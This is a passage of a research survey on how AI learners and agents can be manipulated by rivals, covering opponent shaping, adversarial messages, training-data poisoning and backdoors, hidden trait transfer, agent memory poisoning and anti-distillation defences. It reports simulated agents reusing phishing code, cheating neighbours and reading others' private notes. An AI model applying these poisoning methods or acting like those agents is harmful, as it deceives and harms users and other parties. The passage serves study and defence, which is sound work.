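Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, developed a method called M-FOS that looks much further ahead and doesn't need the opponent's learning rule. It treats the opponent's learning as a second, larger game. Each move in the larger game is a whole episode of the ordinary one:

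1. The two players complete an episode with their current policies.
2. The opponent updates its policy with its own learning algorithm.
3. The shaper looks at both previous policies, or at a record of play, and chooses its policy for the next episode.
4. After many episodes, 100 in the simpler games, the shaper adjusts how it makes these choices so as to raise its total payoff over all of them. It then starts again with a new opponent.

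An early move that lowers an agent's own payoff can be worthwhile if it makes the opponent easier to exploit later. Schroeder de Witt describes M-FOS starting the prisoner's dilemma with tit-for-tat to encourage a naive learner to cooperate. M-FOS also discovered extortion, a known strategy that ties the two players' payoffs together unequally. For example, for every 0.1 that the opponent gains over mutual defection, the extortioner might gain 0.3. The opponent still does best by cooperating, so a learner that maximizes only its own payoff cooperates despite the unequal split.

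M-FOS also exploited LOLA players, but two M-FOS players that trained together learned to cooperate. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise describes exploitation as the common result of training against naive learners and reciprocity as the result of training against another shaper. To train M-FOS agents together, Lu and colleagues first paired them with naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents, because learning from a random start was unstable.

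### One language model shaping another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each copy read a description of the game and answered with a single token, such as "C" for cooperate.

The researchers organised play into trials of five parallel games, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner saw only the latest moves and updated after every episode to raise its payoff in that episode. The shaper also saw how often each combination of moves had occurred since the trial began. It updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff across all episodes. It could therefore learn from five of the opponent's updates before making one of its own.

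After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table compares their average payoffs per round with those of two ordinary learners. In chicken, each player swerves or goes straight. A player does best by going straight when the other swerves, but if neither swerves, the result is disastrous for both.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
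| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the game of chicken, pairs of ordinary learners always ended up with one swerving and the other going straight, but which player swerved varied from run to run. The shaper went straight more and more often early in training, which forced its opponent to learn to swerve.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again. The opponent could have earned a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it ended up with 0.10 because it had learned a policy that was bad for it. Extortion can't explain this result, because extortion leaves the victim with a reason to cooperate.

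The same is true of matching pennies, where the opponent would have earned about 0 by showing heads or tails at random. In those games the two outcomes that favoured the shaper occurred equally often, so the opponent chose each side about half the time but predictably, like player A. A no-regret learner could not keep losing at that rate. ShapeLLM therefore shows how exploitable one common training method can be in a small model, but it does not show that every learner is equally exploitable.

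Two further checks support the conclusion that the shaper was steering the opponent's learning. Giving one ordinary learner a summary of the current episode did not produce the effect, so extra information alone was not enough. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, though it took longer to exploit those that cooperated less at first.

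Shaping could also help both players. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners ended up hunting hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players learned to hunt stags and averaged 3.96. The researchers also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper's own highest payoff came from mutual cooperation. The opponent earned 2.86 instead of 1.00, although its own payoff rules had not changed. The effect of shaping on the opponent thus depends heavily on what the shaper's owner rewards.

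### Irrelevant messages that change what a learner learns

A rival may be able to influence a learner without playing against it. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary that can only add a message to what a learning agent observes. The message doesn't hide the agent's other observations, change its rewards or affect what happens after each action. The adversary can't see the agent's actions or internal parameters. Possible real examples include tags on content that trains a recommender system and market orders placed too far from the current price to be filled.

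The adversary uses a fixed rule that attaches the same message to the same situation throughout the victim's training. To find a harmful rule, the researchers made many random variations of one, trained a victim from scratch under each, and moved the rule towards the variations that did the most damage. For the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, they trained more than eight million victims in two hours on four graphics processors.

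In the pole task, two other control tasks and a simplified version of the video game Breakout, victims trained with the resulting messages did far worse than victims that saw random messages or only zeros. The researchers traced the damage in the pole task to interference within the victim's neural network, where learning from the early part of an episode partly undid learning from the later part. When they rewarded the adversary for helping instead, its messages caused learning from different parts of an episode to reinforce each other, and the victim learned faster.

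The researchers then trained an adversary to take control of the victim later. During the victim's training, the adversary sent messages that taught it to associate certain messages with certain actions. After training, the adversary sent a second set of messages that exploited those associations. In one task, a robot arm had learned to reach for a blue circle, and the adversary could make it reach for a yellow one. Although the adversary had never practised on that victim, it did almost as well as a program that controlled the arm directly.

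A lookup-table learner, which keeps a separate entry for every combination of situation and message, is immune to the attack on training. If the adversary always attaches "red" to a given situation, the learner uses and updates only the "red" entry for that situation. If the adversary had chosen "blue", the learner would have used the "blue" entry, which started with the same values and would have received the same updates. Proposition 1 of the paper proves that the learner's policy is the same whichever rule the adversary uses, provided the entries start out equal for every message.

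A neural network, by contrast, uses the same weights in every situation, so an update for one situation also changes its behaviour in others, and the messages influence those changes. The proof for lookup tables also depends on the messages staying the same. If the adversary switched from "red" to "blue" after training, the victim would use an entry it had never updated and act as if untrained. This would disrupt the victim without giving the adversary control over it.

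Proposition 2 covers any learner that is mathematically guaranteed to eventually find the best policy. If an adversary adds messages, the learner will still find a policy that gets just as much reward, because the messages don't change which actions are rewarded. But the guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes, so the adversary may still slow learning a great deal. Deep learning methods also usually lack this guarantee.

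The simplest defence is to remove inputs that a rival can control and the task doesn't need. This takes knowledge of the task, because an automatic test for useless inputs may miss the rival's messages, which depend on the current situation and so carry relevant information. Lu and colleagues also suggest watching for unfamiliar inputs after training, which could expose an adversary that starts sending different messages. Victims learned to ignore another attack method, which kept adjusting its messages during training without planning for how the victim would develop.

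### Corrupting the payoffs of one learner in a group

Learners are more directly vulnerable if someone can change the payoffs they observe. In *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proved that changing the payoffs one agent observes can mislead a whole group. They studied a class of games with a single equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Each agent sees only its own payoff after each round, and the agents' learning algorithms normally lead them to that equilibrium.

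Without interference, the two firms that share one market price each make 40 units and earn 1,600. An attacker wants the first firm to make 15 fewer units than would maximize its profit, whatever the second firm does. It alters the first firm's profit reports so that this lower output always looks most profitable. The first firm eventually settles at 20 units. The second firm, whose reports are all true, responds by making 50. The price rises from 40 to 50, the first firm's profit falls to 1,000, and the second firm's rises to 2,500.

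The attacker designs the false reports to match the true profit at the quantity where it wants the first firm to settle. At 20 units, the first firm sees its real profit of 1,000. If it tries 35 units, its actual best reply, it earns 1,225, but the attacker reports 775. As the firm settles and experiments less, the attacker has to falsify less.

For this reason, the total false payoff grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Yao and colleagues prove that a total proportional to T^(5/6) is enough against the fastest known algorithm for these games. Ignoring the constant, that is about 2,150 over 10,000 rounds and 100,000 over a million, so the average change per round falls from about 0.22 to 0.10. In simulated markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms, corrupting one firm's payoffs shifted the whole market away from its equilibrium, though by less in larger markets.

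Learning more slowly makes the group harder to mislead. At its fastest setting, the same algorithm still reaches the right equilibrium if the total corruption grows more slowly than T^(3/4), and a slower setting raises that limit. The owner has to accept slower learning even when nobody is attacking, and has to estimate how much corruption to expect.

The attack assumes that the attacker knows the victim's true payoff function and can change each report after seeing the victim's action. A competitor rarely has such access without breaking into a system. It may be able to distort a rival's sales figures within the rules, for example by buying and returning products, but that would be cruder and would cost money.

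### Training a victim through its partner

In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues considered an attacker that can't alter any reports and controls only another agent that the victim encounters during training. The attacker picks a target policy for the victim, then looks for behaviour by the other agent that makes this policy the victim's best choice. To avoid attention, it tries to keep that behaviour as close as possible to the agent's normal behaviour.

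In one experiment, the victim managed a warehouse and the attacker controlled customer demand, which was normally random between 0 and 9 items. The attacker wanted the victim to refill its stock to seven items whenever it had fewer, and otherwise buy nothing. Demanding seven items every time would have worked, but the researchers used a search to find demand patterns that achieved the same result while staying closer to normal. The attack became harder when the attacker had only partial control of demand, or when the victim was less precise in finding its best policy.

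An attacker that can change rewards without limit can always make a target policy look best, but one that can only act through another agent sometimes can't, because nothing that agent could do would make the policy worthwhile. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, so no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP. As with steering mean-based learners, this doesn't rule out attacks on particular victims.

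### From repeated games to deployed agents

Most of these results come from small games with clear payoffs. To repeat them outside the laboratory, an attacker would need, among other things, a victim that keeps learning from its encounters. Many language-model agents run on a model that stays the same while they work, so a rival's moves can change it only if the developer later trains on records of those encounters. Even then, the developer may mix in experience with thousands of other parties, which would dilute any one rival's influence. Garcia Segura and colleagues expect the risk to grow if models learn continually from their interactions. The researchers tested only one small model, and their agents couldn't talk to each other, so it is unclear whether conversation would make shaping easier or harder.

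An attacker also needs to understand how the victim learns. M-FOS and the cheap-talk adversary rely on practice instead of analysing the learning rule. A company could practise against a rival's pricing program if it could buy the same software. This would be much harder with a private system whose training method it could only guess.

Finally, steering takes time to pay off. In the 1,000-round game, the optimiser earned nothing for the first 550 rounds. A learner that counted only the last 100 rounds would have limited the damage. Mid's bad record would have faded about 50 rounds after the optimiser switched to Bottom, leaving the optimiser about 40 profitable rounds instead of 450. But a short memory is only a partial defence, because it gives the learner less evidence to go on, and the learner can be misled by shorter patterns. A rival that can't play against the victim for long enough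 may do better to put material directly into the victim's training data.

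## Poisoning the data and memory a rival learns from

Most of the text in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, comes from the public web, so anyone who publishes a web page can try to influence that stage. The attempt works only if a crawler (a program that downloads pages in bulk) collects the text, the developer's filters keep it, and the model learns something from it that survives later training.

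### From a web page to a training set

Publishing poisoned data can be as simple as making a cheap, ordinary purchase. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues examined large image collections released as lists of web addresses, from which each developer had to download the pictures. Some of the domains had since expired, so anyone could buy one and put new pictures at the listed addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned pictures.

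Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots that many developers train on. Volunteers undo most malicious edits quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

They recommended a fix for each problem. The maker of a list can publish a hash of every file, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that developers can discard anything altered. They would also lose files with harmless changes, such as resized pictures. Wikipedia can take its snapshots in an unpredictable order, or leave out edits that volunteers haven't had time to review. Neither fix helps with a page that was misleading when the crawler first found it, because a hash only proves that a file is unchanged.

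In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how an attacker could poison training data by posting comments on other people's web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as a starting point for training data. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their comments into stored copies of pages and ran those copies through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an openly published training set.

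| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and format | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All five | 0.13% |

After the comments were posted, the filters were the main obstacle, keeping only 5.5% of pages with planted comments. They also kept only 7.2% of pages with genuine comments, so they weren't recognising an attack. Planting text in advertisements failed completely, because Common Crawl saves each page before its advertisements load.

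The 0.13% figure is only a rough guide. Large AI companies may use other crawlers and filters, and some sites block automated comments in ways that aren't visible in a stored copy. A site's terms may also forbid comments that its software accepts.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

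The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models got more text, up to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through this text, meant to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase, in this case producing gibberish. They ran 24 set-ups three times each, for 72 models.

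The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

The same pattern appeared in two other tests. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, poisoned data in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave, made the model obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate.

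Even the gibberish backdoor could be useful to a competitor, whose agent could put the trigger in an ordinary offer and leave the rival's agent unable to reply. But gibberish is simple to teach, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something complicated, such as leaking data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

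Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get them past the filters. At Graf and colleagues' success rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones through, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated software. However, their comments averaged 38 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain roughly a thirtieth as much poisoned text as 250 documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of false claims kept their meaning.

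Graf and colleagues' training runs were not designed as a replication, but they offer some support for the idea that the amount of poisoned text matters more than its share of the training data. The researchers trained models on text containing a small proportion of planted comments that praised one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then measured how often each model rated the favoured answer as more likely. This rate shifted by 9.5 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters trained on roughly 260,000 poisoned tokens. It shifted by 11.1 points in a model with 709 million parameters trained on roughly 280,000 poisoned tokens, even though the larger model was trained on eleven times as much text overall.

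Fine-tuning the models into assistants on clean data removed most of this bias, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Leading models are far larger, so if the trend continues, planted comments at these doses would have little effect on an assistant's brand preferences.

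### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. They can filter out unwanted content, but a trait can pass through text that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict format, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. This "student" became much more likely to prefer owls.

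Harmful tendencies passed in the same way through written reasoning about maths problems, even though the researchers had filtered it to keep only correct and harmless examples. Neither the researchers reading the data nor language-model classifiers could reliably find the hidden traits.

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. They prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Consider a toy model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. It outputs the number a + b, and a measures how much it likes owls. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also changes its number output to 1. A student that starts from the same zeros is then trained only to output 1. Standard training raises both weights equally, so each ends at 0.5, and the student likes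 owls half as much as the teacher. If the student were a different model whose number output depended on b and c instead, learning to output 1 would leave its liking for owls at 0.

A competitor's model is often built on a different base model, so the threat depends on whether traits transfer between model families. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano influenced another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models.

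Other experiments have detected a weak effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The student based on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that animal preferences could pass between small models with different starting weights, training data, sizes or architectures, so no single shared property was necessary. But in one family of models, 97% of students that shared their teacher's base developed a stronger preference than any comparison model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When the starting weights and the order of the training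 data both differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The strongest transfers between different models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

Students that shared a base model with the teacher had no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of its finished text. A company that copies a rival's model from outside will often see only the text.

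Skills seem to follow the same pattern as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at it. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison model. Nemotron reached 80.9% when taught the task directly.

Ordinary prose can transmit traits more reliably than number sequences. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that plants traits through natural-language text and works whichever model writes the data and whichever trains on it. Tang and colleagues note that prose can carry a wider range of meaning than numbers, so subtle hints in the wording may explain part of the effect. Prose might therefore be an effective weapon against most rivals, unlike number sequences.

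### False articles aimed at chatbots

The best-known alleged attempt to feed false material to chatbots involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and similar sources in many languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites had few human readers, the non-profit argued that the articles might be meant for AI crawlers, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

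In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). Across four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network, mainly on narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. They attributed these answers to gaps in the available information rather than successful grooming.

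The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard built its test around the network's own false claims, and some of its prompts assumed a claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. Neither study shows that the articles changed a model through training, since a chatbot can also find them by searching the web when answering. A gap in coverage doesn't rule out manipulation, because a publisher can fill the gap on purpose. But if gaps are the main problem, accurate articles on neglected subjects and better ranking of search results would help more than cleaning the training data.

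### Memory as a faster route

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can absorb false material without any training. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests such agents in two sessions. In the first, the agent reads malicious content in a file or an instruction and may save it. In the second, a user unaware of this gives the agent a harmless task. The attack counts as a success only if the agent saved the content, recalls it, lets it influence the task and causes the specified harm.

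Agents often summarise their notes to save space, and this can make a false note more convincing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can keep a claim but omit who made it and how the agent may use it. For example, "the supplier's website says its parts never fail" might become "this supplier's parts never fail". The agent would then treat an advertisement as its own finding.

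Companies have already tried to influence AI assistants through their memory. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten prompt. The prompt asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These figures count attempts and don't measure how often an assistant's later recommendations changed.

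### Emergence World 2

Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents, published a larger test of agents with lasting memories in September 2026. Its simulation, Emergence World 2, had 80 agents in eight towns. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), seven towns each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth mixed several. The agents could talk, vote, run code and transfer money. All ten agents in the town running on Grok ran out of energy and shut down on the fourth day, so only seven towns faced the researchers' attacks:

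- **Phishing, from day four:** Messages offered free credit through a link to a malicious page. One message appeared to come from another resident, and a later wave put the malicious instructions in the message itself.
- **A false memo, on day ten:** A notice in the town hall's name warned that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI systems, including the town.
- **Exposed notes, on day thirteen:** A search tool let agents read one another's private notes. The researchers told them openly that it came from a hack.

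Inc. Russia reported that agents in all seven towns recognised the phishing and warned others, but some followed the instructions anyway. In the Gemini town, one agent used code from the malicious page to increase its own bank balance. Another identified the attack within minutes, then copied the attacker's style to cheat its neighbours out of money. Three agents in the Mistral town saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

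About 46 hours after the phishing ended, an agent in the Gemini town found the link in an old message and tried to open it again, but the page was offline by then. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* notes that a check right after the attack could have suggested the problem was over.

No town checked the false memo before reacting to it. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but over the next five days agents there referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries. The agent that published the correction made 56 of those queries, so poor circulation of the correction can't explain them. The false story may have persisted through that agent's stored notes or its neighbours' messages.

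The exposed notes tested snooping rather than poisoning. Nine agents in the Gemini town ran 185 searches, 140 of them by one agent, while no agent in the GPT town looked at another agent's notes.

Emergence ran each town only once, so the results show what can happen but not how often, and they aren't enough to rank the models. The company also sells services based on its main conclusion, that safety should depend on the software around agents rather than on their judgment. It has published the data for others to check.

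### Filters, provenance and separate memories

Developers could judge text by its source as well as its content. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot additions. They didn't test these measures. Removing every comment would prevent poisoning through comments but also discard useful discussions.

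Knowing the source of training data helps less when a trusted model's output carries a hidden trait. Draganov and colleagues' attack survived all 11 defences they tried on the training data, including having another model paraphrase every example. They recommend also auditing the trained model and examining its internal workings, though by then the developer has already paid for the training.

Memory is easier to repair, at least in principle. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) calls for records of where each memory came from, checks that nobody has altered it, expiry dates, separate compartments and a way to restore an earlier state. If messages in the Gemini town had expired after a day, the agent couldn't have found the link 46 hours later. Restoring an earlier state is harder, because the owner has to know when the poisoning began and loses any useful information the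 agent has saved since.

Checking each memory separately can miss an attack. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites one that split a harmful goal into fragments, each of which looked innocent by itself. Watching the agent's behaviour for signs of poisoning can raise false alarms. The same paper cites a detector that was accurate in testing but flagged almost all harmless activity that followed the same pattern as an attack.

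Emergence proposes stopping agents from running code from outside sources, sending money to unknown addresses or saving strangers' text in their own notes. The last rule would have kept the attacker's code out of the Mistral agents' notes, but it would also stop a purchasing agent from remembering an honest supplier's prices. The agent could instead store such claims separately, label them with their source and check them before spending money. This only works if the software preserves the labels whenever the agent summarises its notes.

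## Outputs designed to spoil a rival's copy of a model

If a rival is copying a developer's model by distillation, the developer can also poison the rival's training data through the model's answers. The rival sends the model (the teacher) many questions, records its replies, and trains its own model (the student) to predict those replies word by word. Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, are especially valuable because they show how to reach the answer.

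Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and in October 2024 OpenAI encouraged its customers to distil its models through its own service. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) traces the technique to 2006 and cites DistilBERT, a 2019 model that was 40% smaller than Google's BERT and kept 97% of its performance. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

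Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation.

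China rejected such claims and threatened countermeasures if the US used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate in itself, so this defence doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Tom's Hardware objects instead that American developers themselves trained their models on pirated books and scraped articles.

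A developer that wants to stop rivals from copying its model can change the outputs so that customers can still use them but a model trained on them learns little. Other defenses have drawbacks. Copiers respond to account bans by opening new accounts, and hiding the model's reasoning also hides it from customers.

### Antidistillation sampling, step by step

The best-known method of this kind comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token x a probability T(x), and the software normally picks x with a chance proportional to

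exp( log T(x) / τ )

where τ is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common as it rises. Antidistillation sampling adds a second term:

exp( log T(x) / τ + λ · D(x) )

D(x) estimates how much training on x would harm a student model, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. Savani and colleagues call the added term a penalty, although it makes tokens that would harm the student more likely.

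The developer can't see the rival's student, so it estimates D(x) with a stand-in, or proxy. Let θ be the proxy's weights, P(x; θ) the probability it gives to x, and ℓ(θ) its error on some test, such as a set of maths problems. One training step of size η on token x would change the proxy's error by

ℓ(θ + η · ∇log P(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

Calculating this directly would take a separate training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. For very small steps, however, the change divided by η is close to the product of two gradients:

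∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log P(x; θ)

The first gradient is the direction that raises the proxy's error fastest, and the second is the direction in which training on x moves the weights. The product is large when the two point the same way. It also has a second meaning, because it measures how much more likely x becomes when the weights move a little in the harmful direction. That is much easier to calculate:

D(x) ≈ [ log P(x; θ + εg) − log P(x; θ) ] / ε, where g = ∇ℓ(θ)

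The developer computes g once and stores two versions of the proxy, the original and a copy made slightly worse by a step of size ε. Running each version once gives D for every possible next token. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would make a student model worse.

Suppose a teacher solving a maths problem has three candidates for the next word, with τ = 1:

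| Next word | Teacher's own probability | D(x) | Chance with λ = 0.5 | Chance with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear next step | 60% | −1 | 35% | 1% |
| A vaguer phrase | 39.9% | 1 | 64% | 49% |
| A stray foreign word | 0.1% | 4 | 0.7% | 50% |

At the lower setting, the text becomes vaguer but still makes sense. At the higher setting, a word the teacher would almost never have used appears half the time.

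### The price in accuracy and readability

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a Llama student with 3 billion, and chose a proxy from a different family than the student. They compared their method, antidistillation sampling, with raising the temperature, which also spoils the traces, but indiscriminately. Raising the temperature pushed the student's accuracy below its level before any copying only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%. Antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher at 70%. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the student's accuracy falls by about 40% when the method lowers the teacher's by about 20%, but only slightly when temperature alone causes the teacher's loss.

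Customers lose more than the accuracy scores show. Savani and colleagues published sample traces, including one for a question about a painter's income, taken from a setting where the teacher scored about 71%. The reply began with a string of words such as "fiber" and "drinks" and a statement that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests (messages between computer programs), before working out the right answer. At a milder setting, where the teacher scored 82%, the reasoning read normally, but the answer mentioned "Stingy Betty".

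*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the method switched languages partway through English questions, or reached correct answers through incoherent reasoning. A test that marks only the final answer counts such replies as successes. The paper calls this "anti-distillation hacking", since the defence keeps its score while ruining the rest of the reply, which a customer might want to read.

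Visible damage also helps the copier. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that a copier can filter out garbled traces, ask the question again, or have a small model flag the bad ones. They therefore treat the defence as a game:

max over altered outputs, min over training methods: the student's expected error

The developer first chooses altered outputs that stay within a limit on how detectable they are. The copier then picks the training method that gives its student model the lowest error. The developer wants that lowest error to be as high as possible, so a defence that works against only one student model scores badly.

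Hartman and colleagues' own method deletes whole sentences from the teacher's finished trace. It uses attention from later sentences to identify those that strongly influence the rest of the trace. It removes plans, doubts and self-checks (such as "Wait, I made a mistake") first, because these guide the reasoning without adding facts or calculations. The final answer stays the same, and the method needs no proxy.

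A preliminary test supported the idea. After a student trained on a teacher's maths traces, the correlation between their rankings of which sentences mattered rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Students trained on the shortened traces then did worse than those trained on complete ones. But the shortened traces still contain the calculations, so a copier could ask another model to write the missing sentences.

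### What happens when the copier keeps training

Tests of these defences usually measure the student immediately after distillation. A serious competitor would probably then train the student further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, added this step. They used antidistillation sampling at a low setting, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, and a mild one, which cut it by 30%. The table gives the students' average accuracy on three sets of maths problems.

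| Traces the student copied | Qwen 0.5B, before | Qwen 0.5B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low setting | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild setting | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

For the small Qwen student, reinforcement learning removed the damage. But the student that copied nothing also caught up, so by the end copying added only 0.3 points, which left almost no gain for the defence to prevent. Minerva, one of the three problem sets, gives better evidence because copying unaltered traces still added 2.5 points there after reinforcement learning. Students that copied altered traces kept nearly all of that gain.

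The Llama results suggest the opposite. Copying unaltered traces raised the student's final accuracy by 3.6 points, while copying altered ones left it two to three points below a student that had copied nothing. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may simply have had a worse teacher, and accept that the defence can sometimes work. The explanation matters little to the copier, but it matters to the developer because its customers would get the same worse answers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

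Their evidence is stronger against a more common defence, which is to hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary. They had a weak model expand summaries and final answers into plausible full traces, then trained a Llama student on those traces. After reinforcement learning, the student averaged about 22% on the two harder problem sets, the same as a student trained on the teacher's real traces, compared with 16% without copying. Training directly on the summaries brought no lasting gain, and neither did training on the weak model's own solutions. The useful information therefore came from the summaries, but it had to be expanded first.

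On the easiest problem set, the student initially scored lower with the rebuilt traces (36.7%) than without copying (40.7%). A second round of training fixed this. The approach also worked on summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. All the students in these reinforcement learning tests had 3 billion parameters or fewer and worked only on maths, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that real competitors train.

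### Adapters that keep the text fluent

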